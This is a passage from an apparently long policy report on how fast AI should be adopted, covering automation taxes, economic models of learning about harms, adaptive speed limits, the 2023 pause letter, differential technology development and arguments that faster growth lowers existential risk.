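A government has to recognise automation before it can tax it. *The AI Layoff Trap* (2026) presents a model in which each firm's automation reduces demand for other firms' products, presumably because displaced workers spend less. With ten firms, each bears a tenth of the loss it causes, and the ideal tax charges it for the other nine tenths. Purchase records may help the government measure how much each firm has automated, but the same AI subscription can replace one employee and make another more productive.

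A simpler first step would be to stop subsidising automation. According to Beraja and Zorzi, the American tax code already seems to favour it, so a government could suspend part of that advantage while workers adjust. South Korea has cut a tax credit for automation for this reason, and Nevada has put an excise tax on transport companies that use self-driving vehicles.

Foreign competition is a more serious difficulty. Neither Beraja and Zorzi nor Guerreiro and colleagues include a rival country that leaves automation untaxed. If a tax on AI sent work to such a country, workers might lose their jobs to imports instead. Lehr and Restrepo estimate that affected American workers lost 9.5 to 12% of their welfare to competition from China and 1 to 3% to automation, though automation affected far more people.

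### Learning by waiting and learning by doing

The argument from danger starts from the premise that people don't yet know which uses of AI are harmful. If they knew, they could ban those uses and welcome the safe ones. How slowly they should go in the meantime depends on how they find out.

In an example with invented numbers, an AI system has an 80% chance of being safe and a 20% chance of being harmful. In full use, it brings society 10 of benefit a year if it is safe and does 30 of harm a year if it is harmful. People have to decide how widely to use it in each of two years. Full use has an expected value of 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 30 = 2 a year, so it looks worthwhile.

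| How people learn | Can they withdraw the system? | Best scale in year 1 | Expected value over two years |
|---|---|---|---|
| A year of waiting reveals the truth | no | none | 8 |
| A year of waiting reveals the truth | yes | full | 10 |
| Only use can reveal harm, and wider use makes this likelier | no | two thirds | about 4.7 |
| Only use can reveal harm, and wider use makes this likelier | yes | full | 10 |

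If people can withdraw the system, they should use it fully at once, because the first year is a good bet and they can stop after it. If they can't, they should hold back. But if nobody learns anything without using the system, they shouldn't hold back completely. (In the lower two rows, the chance of noticing a harm equals the scale of use, so half of full use gives a 50% chance.)

Acemoglu and Lensman (2024), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, assume that people learn about a new technology's risks by waiting. In their model, each sector of the economy can switch from an old technology to a new one that improves faster. The new technology may turn out to have disastrous uses, and a sector that has switched may then be unable to switch back. If a disaster is coming, the average time until it arrives doesn't depend on how many sectors have switched, so each year without one is evidence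 that none is coming. For example, if people initially see a 50% chance that a disaster is coming, and it would arrive at a rate of 10% a year, ten years without one lower their estimate to 27%.

A sector should switch when

α*Q*N − *Q*O > μλη × [*Q*O/(ρ − *g*O) − (α − δ)*Q*N/(ρ − *g*N)]

The left side is the extra output from switching now, where *Q*N and *Q*O are the quality of the new and old technologies and α is how well the new one suits the sector. On the right, μλ is the current yearly risk of a disaster and η is the chance of being unable to switch back. The bracket is the long-run loss from being stuck, where δ measures the damage, ρ is the discount rate, and *g*N and *g*O are the two technologies' growth rates. The sectors with the least to lose should switch first, and the others should follow slowly, then faster as confidence grows.

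Oddly, the formula implies that a faster-improving technology can call for a slower roll-out, at least after the early years. Acemoglu and Lensman assume that damage grows with the technology's capabilities and exceeds its benefits, so a higher *g*N makes the long-run loss larger. With ρ at 5%, raising *g*N from 2% to 4% triples the part of the loss that comes from the new technology. Most of a faster-improving technology's value also lies far in the future, so a short delay sacrifices relatively little of it, although people waiting for a cure could die in the meantime.

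Firms left to themselves switch to AI too soon because they bear only part of the damage. Sectors may also switch in the wrong order. For example, a social media company could profit from AI-made disinformation that does great harm to democracy. Acemoglu and Lensman show that taxes set separately for each sector would correct both mistakes. A government that can't set such taxes could still do some good by banning the technology in the most dangerous sectors until the risk has fallen.

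In *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, Gans (2024) assumes that people learn about harms only by using AI. If they can reverse adoption, they may be right to adopt AI fully even when they expect it to do harm at first, because what they learn can outweigh that harm. If they can't reverse it, optimists who would have adopted AI fully become more careful, while mild pessimists who would have refused it altogether try some. In the example above, if the chance of harm rises to 26%, full use loses 0.4 a year on average. Even then, if use is irreversible and the only way to learn, the best choice is to start at about 47% of full scale.

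Gans agrees with Acemoglu and Lensman that irreversible steps can call for caution. They disagree about whether people can detect a harm without experiencing it. For AI, that depends on the harm. Gans thinks laboratory tests work well for products that behave the same way outside the laboratory, and less well for products that change how people behave. A test can show whether a model can write a working exploit, but not how years of chatbot use affect the way students learn. Schools are an especially hard case because Acemoglu and Lensman also cite them as a place where adoption may be impossible to undo.

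### A speed limit that follows the evidence

In *Technology Speed Limits*, Koh and Sanguanmoo (2026) assume that people may learn about a technology both when it reaches a larger scale and as time passes at the same scale. Some facts take both scale and time to discover. Neither a long trial with a thousand people nor a month of use by everyone would reveal a side effect that appears only after ten years in one user out of a million.

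In the model, the technology is either good or bad. Society gains more the further a good technology scales and loses more the further a bad one does. A company chooses the scale in each period and can never reduce it. The company cares less about harms than about gains. If society stands to gain or lose 10 with equal probability, for example, the company might gain 10 or lose only 2, so the bet has an expected value of 0 for society but 4 for the company. The company may know more about the technology than the regulator, and the regulator doesn't know how much more, or how skewed the company's interests are.

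The regulator could respond with a tax, a fixed cap or something more elaborate. Koh and Sanguanmoo recommend an "adaptive speed limit". In each period, the cap is the scale the regulator would choose if it controlled the technology itself and had only its own information. The company pays nothing for staying below the cap and may not exceed it. The regulator raises the cap as good news arrives and holds it steady after bad news.

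Their first theorem is that no other scheme has a better worst case than the speed limit, whatever the company knows and however skewed its interests are. If the company knows nothing that the regulator doesn't, no scheme can beat the regulator's own best plan. The harder step is to show that the speed limit never does worse than that plan. The company can depart from the plan only by going slower, and since it likes risk more than society does, any reason it has to slow down is also a good reason for society to want it to. The regulator therefore benefits from what the company knows without having to ask.

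The second theorem is about whether the regulator will stick to the policy. If the technology has a finite number of possible scales, then among schemes with this guarantee, the adaptive speed limit is the only one the regulator never has reason to replace. Whatever has happened so far, no other scheme would do at least as well in every case and better in some. That is an advantage over the robot tax of Guerreiro and colleagues, which a government would want to bring back. But the regulator in the model cares only about society's welfare, and a real one may face lobbying or an election.

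These theorems show what kind of limit to have, but not how high it should be. A regulator who wrongly believes that a dangerous technology is safe will set the cap too high, and an equally mistaken company will go right up to it. A regulator who knew the company well might also do better on average with a scheme designed for that company. Koh and Sanguanmoo also leave open who should set the limits and how to enforce them. Their "scale" can mean either development or deployment, although a limit on training new models would work quite differently from a limit on selling existing ones.

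### Waiting for a defence

Waiting may also allow time to fix a bad technology. In an extension of the model, a bad technology can become good at a certain rate, for instance because researchers find a technical fix or a government passes the right law. Koh and Sanguanmoo assume that this is no easier at a large scale than at a small one. If the rate is, for example, 10% a year while the technology is used at a small scale and 2% a year once it is everywhere, five years at a small scale give a 39% chance of a fix, compared with less than 10% at a large scale. The best policy is still an adaptive speed limit, with a cap that accounts for this second advantage of waiting.

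This is a formal version of the hope that a pause could prevent the gap from opening. It assumes that fixes are at least as easy to find when the technology is small as when it is large, which fails if researchers can find a fix only by studying systems more capable than the limit allows. It also assumes that fixes arrive at a given rate without anyone paying for them, but a government that slowed AI and funded no safety research might gain very little from the extra time.

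### One regulator and visible harms

Acemoglu and Lensman, Gans, and Koh and Sanguanmoo all assume that a single authority is in charge. Gans admits that real policymakers have at most national power, and notes that countries can learn from one another's experience. Each country then has a reason to wait and let others take the risk, and if they all wait, they learn too little.

A national limit works best against harms that stay within the country. A government that keeps AI out of its schools protects its pupils whatever its neighbours do. If the danger is an AI-designed virus, however, a cautious country gives up the benefits of AI and remains exposed to other countries' mistakes. A joint limit would solve this, but antitrust law and rivalry between states are obstacles.

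All of these models also require people to notice harms in time. The PHP2Shell attacks began before the fix was out, so a regulator who reviewed the evidence once a year would have been far too late. Other harms are slow to appear. If a harm takes at least ten years to show, nine years without it are no evidence of safety. Learning by doing also requires people to survive the harms they learn from. Gans concentrates on familiar harms, such as lost jobs, misinformation and cyberattacks, and his conclusions don't apply to a catastrophe that leaves nobody able to change course.

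### Calls for a pause

People worried about how fast machines were changing long before computers existed. In an 1872 passage that Koh and Sanguanmoo quote, Samuel Butler wrote that he feared none of the machines of his day, only the "extraordinary rapidity" with which they were changing. He wanted people to destroy the more advanced ones.

The best-known modern appeal is much milder. In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit, published an open letter asking all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. The signatories wanted the pause to be public and verifiable and to include all the main developers, and they asked governments to impose a moratorium if the companies wouldn't agree to one quickly. They wanted laboratories and independent experts to use the time to write shared safety rules, with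 outside auditors, that would make systems "safe beyond a reasonable doubt". They asked only for a step back from the race towards ever-larger, unpredictable models, not for a halt to AI development in general.

More than 1,000 researchers and executives signed a call to pause AI development, among them the AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio, Elon Musk and Daron Acemoglu, according to Oman Observer's *The right way to regulate AI*. No discernible pause followed. The commentary describes the signatories' reasoning as the precautionary principle, under which people should slow down and learn more if an activity could cause irreparable harm.

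In the models' terms, the signatories mainly hoped that protection would be developed during the pause. At the invented rate of 10% a year, a six-month pause gives only about a 5% chance of a fix. It would have helped much only if the work had gone unusually fast or the pause had led to a lasting agreement.

The letter also sets a more demanding condition, which has no end date. It says developers should build powerful systems only once they are confident that the effects will be positive and the risks manageable, and that they should be more confident when the possible effects are larger. This is stricter than the adaptive speed limit it resembles, because Koh and Sanguanmoo's regulator weighs expected gains against expected losses and may allow a step that could turn out badly. If people can learn about some harms only through use, as Gans thinks, a rule that requires confidence first could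 block a system for ever. In the two-year example, where a partial roll-out was worth about 4.7, society would gain nothing under such a rule. A pause on training is less restrictive because people can keep using existing systems and learning from them.

Koh and Sanguanmoo call the letter premature in hindsight. They write that more powerful systems have not caused significant harm and that building them has taught people a great deal. They wrote this in June 2026, a few months before the PHP2Shell attacks. A precaution isn't a mistake just because the danger didn't appear, any more than fire insurance is a mistake for someone whose house never burns down. Still, three years without a disaster should make people somewhat less worried about the kind of systems the letter was about, though not necessarily about much more capable ones.

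The idea of slowing AI may be gaining political support. Koh and Sanguanmoo quote a 2026 encyclical in which Pope Leo XIV asks for political involvement "capable of slowing things down when everything is accelerating". They don't call for a limit now. They think the world may still be some way from needing one, and that governments may fail to impose one even when it is needed.

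## The view that the order of technologies should be changed

A general pause on AI would also hold back the work that makes AI safer. Some people would therefore slow only the dangerous technologies and speed up the protective ones, so that protection comes first. This policy is called differential technology development.

The earlier example of a dangerous technology and its defence shows the appeal of this view. With five years between them, the chance of disaster was 13.9%, and delaying both didn't change it. Bringing the defence forward by two years cuts the exposure to three years and the chance of disaster to about 8.6%, without delaying the technology.

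### Bostrom's two definitions

The philosopher Nick Bostrom (2002) gave the policy its name in *Existential Risks*. He thought that a ban on a technology with large commercial potential would probably fail, because too many governments and companies could develop it. An imperfect ban may be enough against some dangers, but he was also considering destructive nanobots that copy themselves in the wild, where a single breach could be fatal. Because people have some influence over how fast technologies develop and which come first, he wanted them to slow the implementation of dangerous technologies and speed up that of beneficial ones, "especially those that ameliorate the hazards posed by other technologies".

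Bostrom reworded this in 2019, replacing the "implementation" of technologies with their "development". Nielsen (2024) quotes both versions in *Notes on Differential Technological Development* but says little about the difference. The change matters for AI because a government that wanted to hold back implementation could let a company train a model that designs viruses, provided that only a few approved laboratories used it. To hold back development, the government would have to stop the training.

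Nielsen thinks Bostrom was too quick to dismiss bans. A ban can be useful even if some people get around it. Anders Sandberg reviewed the history of bans in a chapter called *Differential Technology Development* and found none that worked perfectly. They worked better when the technology needed large and visible equipment, when few people wanted it, or when one authority made the decisions. American limits on exporting encryption failed in the 1990s because code is easy to copy, while bans on cloning people have held mainly because there is little demand. Training a leading AI model takes a data centre that an inspector could find, but copying a finished model is easy and demand is enormous. A ban might therefore delay the first dangerous model, but it would do little once somebody had released one.

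### Three kinds of protective technology

Sandberg had earlier helped turn Bostrom's idea into a proposal for research policy. Sandbrink, Hobbs and colleagues (2022) set it out in *Differential technology development*, which a journal published two years later as *Risk-sensitive innovation*. They divide protective technologies into safety, defensive and substitute technologies, according to how each reduces risk.

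A safety technology modifies the risky technology itself. One example is training a chatbot to refuse to explain how to grow a pathogen. An older example is the permissive action link, an electronic lock that the United States began fitting to nuclear weapons in the 1960s. A safety technology does little good unless the people who run the risky technology cooperate. Sandberg reports that military resentment delayed the locks for years, and that officers may have set the codes to all zeros.

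A defensive technology protects against a risky one without changing it. An email filter that catches AI-written phishing messages works whether or not the AI's developer cares about phishing. A substitute technology replaces a riskier one and gives the same benefit. A drug company that needs to know the shapes of proteins could use a model that only predicts them, instead of a general-purpose agent that can also plan experiments and order materials. But customers have to be willing to switch, and a product that does less can be hard to sell.

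The boundaries are loose. Sandberg counts seat belts and airbags as defensive because they don't change the basic car, but a manufacturer still has to build them in. By that standard, a refusal trained into a chatbot could count as defensive too. For policy, it is probably more useful to ask who has to act: the developer of the risky technology, its users, or the people it might harm.

### Foreseeing effects and changing the timing

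The policy requires people to foresee what a technology will do and to speed up or delay its arrival. Sandbrink and colleagues conclude that both are sometimes possible.

Predictions about a technology can be badly wrong. In the 1960s Pyotr Ufimtsev worked in the Soviet Union on surfaces that don't reflect radar. Officials told him that the work had no significant military value, and the censors let him publish it. American engineers translated his book and used it in their stealth bomber project. Sandberg, who tells this story, still thinks prediction is feasible when the danger comes from a technology's defining feature, when the technology improves in small steps, or when it spreads slowly. Physicists could tell that a nuclear bomb would be far more destructive than a conventional one because nuclear reactions release so much more energy. Anyone who had watched language models' prose steadily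 improve could predict that they would make scams more convincing.

Sandberg expects the policy to work less well for general-purpose technologies, because their effects are indirect and mixed. This is a serious problem for anyone who wants to classify AI as a whole, since AI is a general-purpose technology. It matters less to a funder who only has to judge whether a better phishing filter would do more good than harm.

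Sandbrink and colleagues suggest influencing the timing of technologies through government research budgets and regulation, philanthropic research funding, and companies' own social responsibility policies. A government could, for instance, pay for better screening of DNA orders while requiring a licence for experiments that make viruses more contagious. A foundation could fund a vaccine that no company expects to profit from. An AI company could show a new model to the people who maintain important software before selling it to others.

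Markets sometimes make a technology safer without outside help. Three de Havilland Comets, the first commercial jets, crashed in their first year, and rival manufacturers quickly learned to build safer aircraft. Nielsen argues from this case that markets supply safety well when a danger is immediate and obvious to the customer, but badly when the harm falls on people other than the customer, takes decades to appear or is hard to measure. Many of AI's possible harms are of the second kind, so a push from governments or donors would make the most difference there.

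Changing the order is easier because the protective fields are small. *Preparing for Launch*, by Fist, Burga and Hwang, estimates that technical research on AI misuse and misalignment receives roughly $100 million a year and accounts for about 2% of published AI papers. Another $50 million would raise that budget by half but would be a tiny fraction of the industry's spending on data centres. Progress may not increase in proportion to funding, however. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (2026) warns that as AI takes over more of AI research, safety may be harder to speed up than capabilities because it is harder to measure.

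Sandberg sees a further advantage in speeding up protective technologies: a single willing funder can start one, whereas preventing a dangerous technology requires everyone to hold back. If 20 funders decide independently and each has a 10% chance of backing a project, the chance that at least one does so is 1 − 0.9^20, or about 88%. However, the same calculation applies to a harmful project that each funder has a 10% chance of mistaking for a protective one.

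### Defensive acceleration

Vitalik Buterin, who co-founded the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, proposed a version of this policy in 2023 that he called "d/acc", short for defensive acceleration. Bostrom had suggested in 2019 that if destructive technologies became widely available, the only way to contain them might be ubiquitous surveillance or a single world power. Buterin thought such a response could itself be a disaster. Fist and colleagues say he wanted wide-ranging research into defences that would avoid centralised control. He would presumably prefer measures such as air filters in schools to surveillance of laboratories.

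The Institute for Progress (IFP), a think tank in Washington, has suggested what such a programme should build first. In 2025 it published *The Launch Sequence*, a collection of proposals for using AI to advance science and security. The editors chose projects that companies are unlikely to pay for and that somebody could complete or at least set up by 2030. One of them, the Great Refactor, would use AI to rewrite important open-source software to remove memory-safety flaws, which let an attacker read or overwrite parts of a computer's memory. Another would sequence all the genetic material in samples and use AI to spot new pathogens, without anyone having to know in advance what to look for. *16 Concrete, Ambitious AI Project Proposals for Science and Security*, which lists the whole collection, also includes Operation Patchlight, a plan to give defenders an advantage in cybersecurity.

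Some of this work is now under way. According to IFP, Herbie Bradley, who co-proposed the Great Refactor, has won grants to explore founding a non-profit for it, and Simon Grimm is expanding genetic sequencing at the Nucleic Acid Observatory. These projects suggest that philanthropists can get protective work started, but neither shows that a defence has arrived sooner than it otherwise would have. The idea has also spread beyond IFP. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) lists cybersecurity tools that favour defenders among its priorities, along with faster patching of critical infrastructure.

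Waiting is sometimes better than starting early. Fist and colleagues give the example of formal verification, in which engineers prove mathematically that a program does what it should. When they wrote, doing this for all critical infrastructure would have been extremely expensive, but they expected better AI to make it affordable, perhaps suddenly. A government would waste money by paying for it too soon, but in the meantime it could reform its slow rules for buying software so that it was ready when the price fell.

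*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) is pessimistic about the whole approach, because defences would have to work against every weapon of mass destruction that AI might put within reach. Threats of retaliation wouldn't deter terrorists, so the defences would have to stop every attack. If there were five such weapons and each defence had a 90% chance of working, the chance that all five worked would be only 59%. This is a good argument against relying on defence alone, but few supporters of the approach do. Fist and colleagues think attackers have the advantage in parts of biology and that defences such as germ-killing ultraviolet lamps would be adopted too slowly to stop the worst pandemics. For those cases they also want to restrict access by having companies that make DNA to order check both the sequence and the customer.

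Their own objection to differential technology development is that it considers only risks. They cite a list of medical technologies, including a malaria vaccine and a tuberculosis vaccine for adults, that would together save about 3.6 million lives a year. Bringing all of them forward by one year would therefore save about that many lives, even if AI posed no danger. In this report's terms, the policy can close the gap by advancing benefits as well as defences.

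### Tools that help workers

Some economists apply the same reasoning to jobs. They want developers to build tools that make workers more productive before, or instead of, tools that replace them. Daron Acemoglu has argued that markets left alone tend to produce too much automation. Anton Korinek and Joseph Stiglitz argue that when a government can't fully compensate the people who lose from new technology, it may be worth steering innovation towards technologies that raise demand for labour.

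A hypothetical call centre employs 100 people at $40,000 a year each. One AI tool would do the work of 50 of them for $30,000 a year per worker replaced, saving the firm $500,000 a year. Those 50 workers would find other jobs at $32,000 a year, losing $400,000 a year in total. A different tool would help all 100 workers solve customers' problems faster. It would be worth $300,000 a year, with $200,000 going to the firm and $100,000 to the workers in higher pay.

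The firm will buy the first tool, although society would gain $100,000 from it and $300,000 from the other. Developers know what firms will buy, so they may never build the other tool. A tax on automation would come too late if firms had no better tool to buy. Steering is meant to act earlier, for example through research grants for tools that assist workers.

It is hard to tell which tools those are. Suppose a tool lets each of a firm's 100 workers handle 25% more calls. If the firm's business grows by 25%, it still needs all 100 people. If business stays the same, 80 people can do the work, and a tool designed to assist workers has eliminated 20 jobs. The outcome depends on the firm's customers, and the designers may have no way to predict it.

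### Choosing between two paths

Anyone who steers innovation has to choose a direction before knowing its effects. *Regulating the Direction of Innovation* (Gans, 2024) models this problem. In the model, researchers can develop a general-purpose technology along two paths, A and B. Path A suits some sectors of the economy better, and path B suits others. Each research success raises the quality of the path being researched by one step. Either path may prove harmful, and people find out only by using the technology.

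Left to themselves, too many scientists choose whichever path is ahead. The scientists on a path share its rewards equally, so a newcomer considers the average reward there and ignores the harm to the other path from losing a researcher. This supports the case for steering, as does the history of nuclear reactors. Reactors cooled with heavy water were at first cheaper to run than those cooled with ordinary "light" water, and probably safer. But the designers of nuclear submarines chose light water, private companies built on their work, and the other designs fell behind.

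Governments may still have reason to favour the leading path, because a harmful technology can be worth using if it is good enough. If each step of quality adds 10 units of value and the harm removes 15, a technology does a net 5 units of damage after one step and a net 5 of good after two. More research on the leading path can therefore serve as insurance by making the technology valuable enough to outweigh its harm. Gans shows that if each path has an even chance of being harmful and the harm is at least one and a half times the value of a step, a planner should never favour the leading path more than the market does. If the harm is smaller, the planner may want to favour it more than the market does.

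He also compares ways to intervene once people know that a path is harmful. Each sector has a number *i*, from 0 for the one that suits A best to 1 for the one that suits B best. A is worth (1 − *i*)*Q*A to a sector and B is worth *iQ*B, where *Q* is quality. Firms that ignore the harm choose A whenever it is worth more, so A's share of the economy is *Q*A/(*Q*A + *Q*B). The harm also shrinks as *i* rises, so a planner would use the same formula after subtracting 15 from A's quality. The table applies this to a harmful A and a harmless B with a quality of 10, and adds up the value over all sectors.

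| Quality of A | Policy | Share using A | Value to society |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | none | two thirds | 5.0 |
| 20 | ban on using A | none | 5.0 |
| 20 | tax on A equal to its harm | one third | 5.8 |
| 10 | ban on research into A, which stays in use | half | 1.9 |
| 10 | ban on using A | none | 5.0 |

When A's quality is 20, banning it is no better than ignoring the harm, because the sectors that benefit most from A lose it. A tax leaves A in use only where it does more good than B would. A ban on research has the worst result, since it prevents A from improving while people go on using it. This result slightly understates the value of research bans, because a government that thought a technology too harmful to study would presumably ban its use as well, and the value would then be 5 again.

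Gans finds that liability, under which firms pay for harm after it happens, does at least as well as the tax. Firms then also allow for harms that nobody has yet confirmed, which a tax on known harms would miss. But he limits the payment to what the technology has earned, and no company could compensate the victims of a pandemic. He also accepts that the case for bans would be stronger if the harm exceeded the most the technology could be worth (20 in this example). His model is therefore a good reason to prefer taxes and liability to bans for moderate harms, but it does little to weaken Bostrom's argument about disasters.

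### The difficulty of saying what is defensive

Much of this depends on telling protective technologies from dangerous ones, and Nielsen doubts that people reliably can. The missile shield that Ronald Reagan proposed in the 1980s looks purely defensive, but many analysts objected that a country behind it would have less to fear from retaliation and so might be more willing to strike first. Brain–computer interfaces might help people keep up with advanced AI, or might let companies and governments manipulate their users. In 2002, Bostrom himself put surveillance among the technologies to pursue vigorously because it makes rules easier to enforce, but Nielsen expects it to increase risk by default. Nielsen has often heard well-informed people say that the answer in such cases is obvious and then give opposite answers. Even a software patch can point attackers to the flaw it fixes, as the PHP2Shell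 patch did.

The objection seems strongest where a rival will respond to the defence. A missile shield may lead the other side to build more missiles, but a hospital's new ventilation system gives nobody a reason to attack. Nielsen's own examples of clearly protective work, flame-retardant building materials and safer aircraft, also involve no adversary. The case for differential technology development is therefore stronger for accidents and disease than for contests between states.

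Sandberg replies that people often disagree about whether a technology is good overall but disagree less about what would make it safer. Someone who loves AI and someone who fears it can both want better email filters. *Beyond Defensive Technology* raises the possibility of designing technologies that work only when used for defence. For example, a service that searches code for flaws might accept only code that customers can prove they maintain. That would keep attackers off the service, though they could still use another model on public code.

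A funder can reduce the risk even if some choices turn out badly. In the hazard example, suppose that a well-chosen project brings the defence forward by two years, while a badly chosen one brings the danger forward by two years. The chance of disaster is 13.9% if the funder does nothing, 8.6% after a good choice and 18.9% after a bad one. A funder who chooses well 80% of the time lowers the average to about 10.7%, but one who chooses well only half the time achieves almost nothing. Someone who funds flame-retardant materials will probably choose well more than 80% of the time, while someone who funds brain–computer interfaces to protect people from AI may do so only about half the time. Nielsen recommends independent evaluators with varied backgrounds who keep revising their judgements, and he leaves open whether the category is defined well enough to be useful.

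*Enlightenment Values in a Vulnerable World* objects that people who steer technology have motives besides improving the world. Canada, for instance, banned margarine from 1886 to 1949, largely because the dairy industry lobbied for the ban. Nielsen adds that the policy relies on more technology to fix the problems technology causes, which shifts power towards people with technical skills. Sandbrink and colleagues call the policy one lens for finding options, which people should then examine more broadly, and don't offer it as a complete system of governance.

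### When the cure comes from the poison

Some defences depend on the danger they protect against. Scientists may need a virus before they can make a vaccine, and a model that finds flaws for defenders can find them for attackers too. In such cases, hurrying the defence also hurries the danger. Suppose research that brings the defence forward by two years also brings the danger forward by one. The exposure is four years and the chance of disaster is 11.3%, so the project achieves less than half of the intended reduction in risk. If it brings the danger forward by two years, the chance returns to 13.9% and people lose two safe years.

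One reply is that a few people can have a dangerous technology before everyone does. Bostrom wanted defences against nanotechnology to be in place before offensive capabilities reached "many independent powers", which allows a small group to study the danger first. *Safety regulators* similarly argues that developing a risky capability can be worthwhile if its safeguard arrives before the harm does. Staged access applies this idea to AI by giving a capable model to defenders or vetted users before releasing it to everyone, as in Anthropic's Project Glasswing. This works only if nobody steals the model in the meantime, so one of the proposals in *The Launch Sequence* is a plan to protect American AI systems from theft by other states.

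Other defences can be developed without first creating the threat. Protective clothing and ultraviolet lamps can work against viruses that nobody has yet made. Large quantum computers, if engineers manage to build them, could break most of the encryption now in use, and Sandberg says the US National Security Agency, Google and others are racing to put quantum-resistant encryption in place first. They could start early because mathematicians had worked out the attack long before anyone had a machine to carry it out. Preparing this early is harder for AI systems themselves, since some dangerous behaviour may appear only in models that are already capable of it.

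Bostrom's 2002 paper contains the extreme case, an argument for the early development of superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. He thought superintelligence was dangerous but that humanity would have to face the danger sooner or later. He wanted it early because he thought it could advise on policy and shorten the time between the first dangerous nanobots and an adequate defence against them. Nielsen answers that this isn't obvious, since a superintelligence that helped attackers more than defenders would make matters worse. He suspects that few people would now call work on superintelligence protective, and that opinion has changed partly because people in 2002 worried more about nanotechnology. Yet he has gradually come to think it plausible that superintelligence will be essential for building defences. Anyone persuaded of that has a reason to speed up AI, the technology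 that many supporters of differential development most want to slow.

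## The view that faster progress shortens the danger

If good defences depend on advanced AI, one way to get them sooner is to speed everything up, without trying to separate protective technologies from dangerous ones. People who hold this view accept that the dangers will arrive earlier, but expect society to get past them earlier too.

In the running hazard example, doubling the speed of all progress cuts the gap from 5 years to 2.5 and the chance of disaster from 13.9% to about 7.2%. At half speed, the gap would be 10 years and the chance about 25.9%. A permanent slowdown therefore lengthens the dangerous period, unlike the 10-year delay discussed earlier, which only postponed it.

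### State risk and transition risk

Speed helps in this example because the danger adds up with each year that people spend without a defence. This kind of danger is called state risk, and living with large nuclear arsenals is a real case. Transition risk comes from passing through a step, however long the step takes. Switching on the first superintelligent AI might be such a step. *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* traces the distinction to Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*, which called transition risk "step risk", and credits the newer name to the philosopher Toby Ord.

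If the technology had a 13.9% chance of going disastrously wrong when people first used it, reaching that moment twice as fast would leave the chance unchanged. Hurrying would raise the chance if researchers were using the time beforehand to make that first use safer.

McAleese (2022), in *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?*, guessed that a superintelligence built in 2022 would have had a 50% chance of causing an existential catastrophe, meaning human extinction or something equally final, and that each further year of safety research would lower that chance by about one percentage point. Waiting a year adds only about 0.0001 points of risk from asteroids and other natural dangers, which is too little to justify hurrying. Dangers that people create are larger. A much-cited figure for the total hazard today is 0.1% a year, and *Existential Risk and Growth* (Trammell and Aschenbrenner,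 2024) also uses it. Even at that rate, a year's delay would remove ten times as much risk as it added. McAleese calls his estimates very uncertain, and delay would add more risk than it removed if a year of safety research lowered the chance of catastrophe by less than a tenth of a point.

### Why growth might lower total risk

Trammell and Aschenbrenner make the most careful case for speed. In their simplest model, the yearly hazard δ depends only on society's level of technology, *A*. Adding up the hazard over all future years gives the cumulative risk *X*, and the chance of surviving for good is e^(−*X*). Since technology passes through each level once, they can add up over levels instead of years:

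*X* = ∫ δ(*A*) × (d*t*/d*A*) d*A*

Here d*t*/d*A* is the time that society spends on each unit of progress. Faster progress shortens it at every level and leaves the hazard at that level unchanged, so *X* falls.

Suppose that at today's pace society faces a hazard of 0.1% a year for 20 years, then 1% a year for 30 years, and then none. The hazard summed over all years, *X*, is 0.32, and the chance of catastrophe is about 27%. At double speed, *X* is 0.16 and the chance is about 15%. But society would reach the more dangerous period after 10 years instead of 20, so for a while the acceleration would look like a mistake.

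A commenter on *Leopold Aschenbrenner returns to X-risk and growth*, a forum post about an earlier version of the paper, objected that the argument probably fails if the peak in risk is high enough. The objection is a good one if society can stop before the peak. If society will cross it anyway, a higher peak is only more reason to cross quickly. Staying at a risk of 0.1% a year forever makes catastrophe certain eventually, but that risk takes 320 years to add up to the 27% that comes from going ahead at the normal pace. Someone who cares mainly about the next few generations could reasonably prefer to stop. Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2025) concede in conference slides on the paper that concern for the short term can justify slower technology.

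The model also depends on the hazard eventually falling towards zero. If it never does, catastrophe is certain at any speed, and faster progress may only bring it sooner.

### Richer societies may buy more safety

Trammell and Aschenbrenner's reason to expect the hazard to fall is that safety is a luxury. In a fuller version of the model,

hazard = constant × *A*^α × *x*^β

where *A* now also measures how much society could consume, and *x* is the share that it does consume. It gives up the rest for safety, for example by banning a profitable but risky process or paying for pandemic detection. They assume that β is larger than α, so a society that froze its consumption and put all further growth into safety would become steadily safer.

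A poor society has urgent uses for its income and gives up little of it for safety. As it gets richer, another holiday or a bigger car matters less, and survival matters more because life is better. If policy is optimal, the hazard therefore rises at first and later falls, a pattern that Trammell and Aschenbrenner call an "existential risk Kuznets curve", after a similar curve for pollution. How far the hazard falls depends on γ, which measures how quickly extra consumption loses its value. When γ is 1, each doubling of consumption adds the same amount to wellbeing. Humanity has a chance of surviving indefinitely in the model only when γ is above 1, which means that wellbeing has an upper limit however much people consume.

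With γ at 1.5, growth at 2% a year and today's hazard at about 0.1%, the chance of survival in the model is roughly 65%. Jumping ten years ahead would add only 0.7 percentage points. Permanently doubling the growth rate would at least halve the cumulative risk, raising the chance of survival to about 80% or more. But with these settings the hazard eventually falls by only 0.4% a year, so it takes over 170 years to halve. The model is therefore more useful for thinking about the coming centuries than about a five-year gap between an AI danger and its defence.

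In the December 2025 version of their paper, Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2025) conclude that the lowest-risk growth rate is typically above zero and "may easily be high". Popular accounts go further. *AI acceleration*, an essay based on the paper in the newsletter Faster, Please!, ends by suggesting that slowing AI may be the biggest risk of all. But the paper is about speeding up all technology, and AI is only one technology. Trammell and Aschenbrenner say that holding back some technologies while promoting others may reduce risk more than a general acceleration. They also say that their result is no argument against regulating risky technologies, because growth makes people safer partly by bringing strict regulation sooner.

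### If safety doesn't keep up

All of this assumes that safety speeds up along with technology. Suppose that faster research halves the wait for the danger in the running example but doesn't speed up the defence, which depends on laws and installation. The danger then arrives in year 1 instead of year 2 and the defence still arrives in year 7, so the chance of disaster rises from 13.9% to 16.5%. If the defence arrived just one year earlier, in year 6, the chance would stay at 13.9%, even though the defence would have sped up less than the danger.

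Trammell and Aschenbrenner give a more extreme example, in which safety improves with time alone, regardless of technology. The hazard is *A* divided by the square of (1 + *t*), where *t* is the number of years from now. If *A* grows like the square root of (1 + *t*), the cumulative risk is finite and people may survive, but if it grows faster than (1 + *t*), catastrophe is certain.

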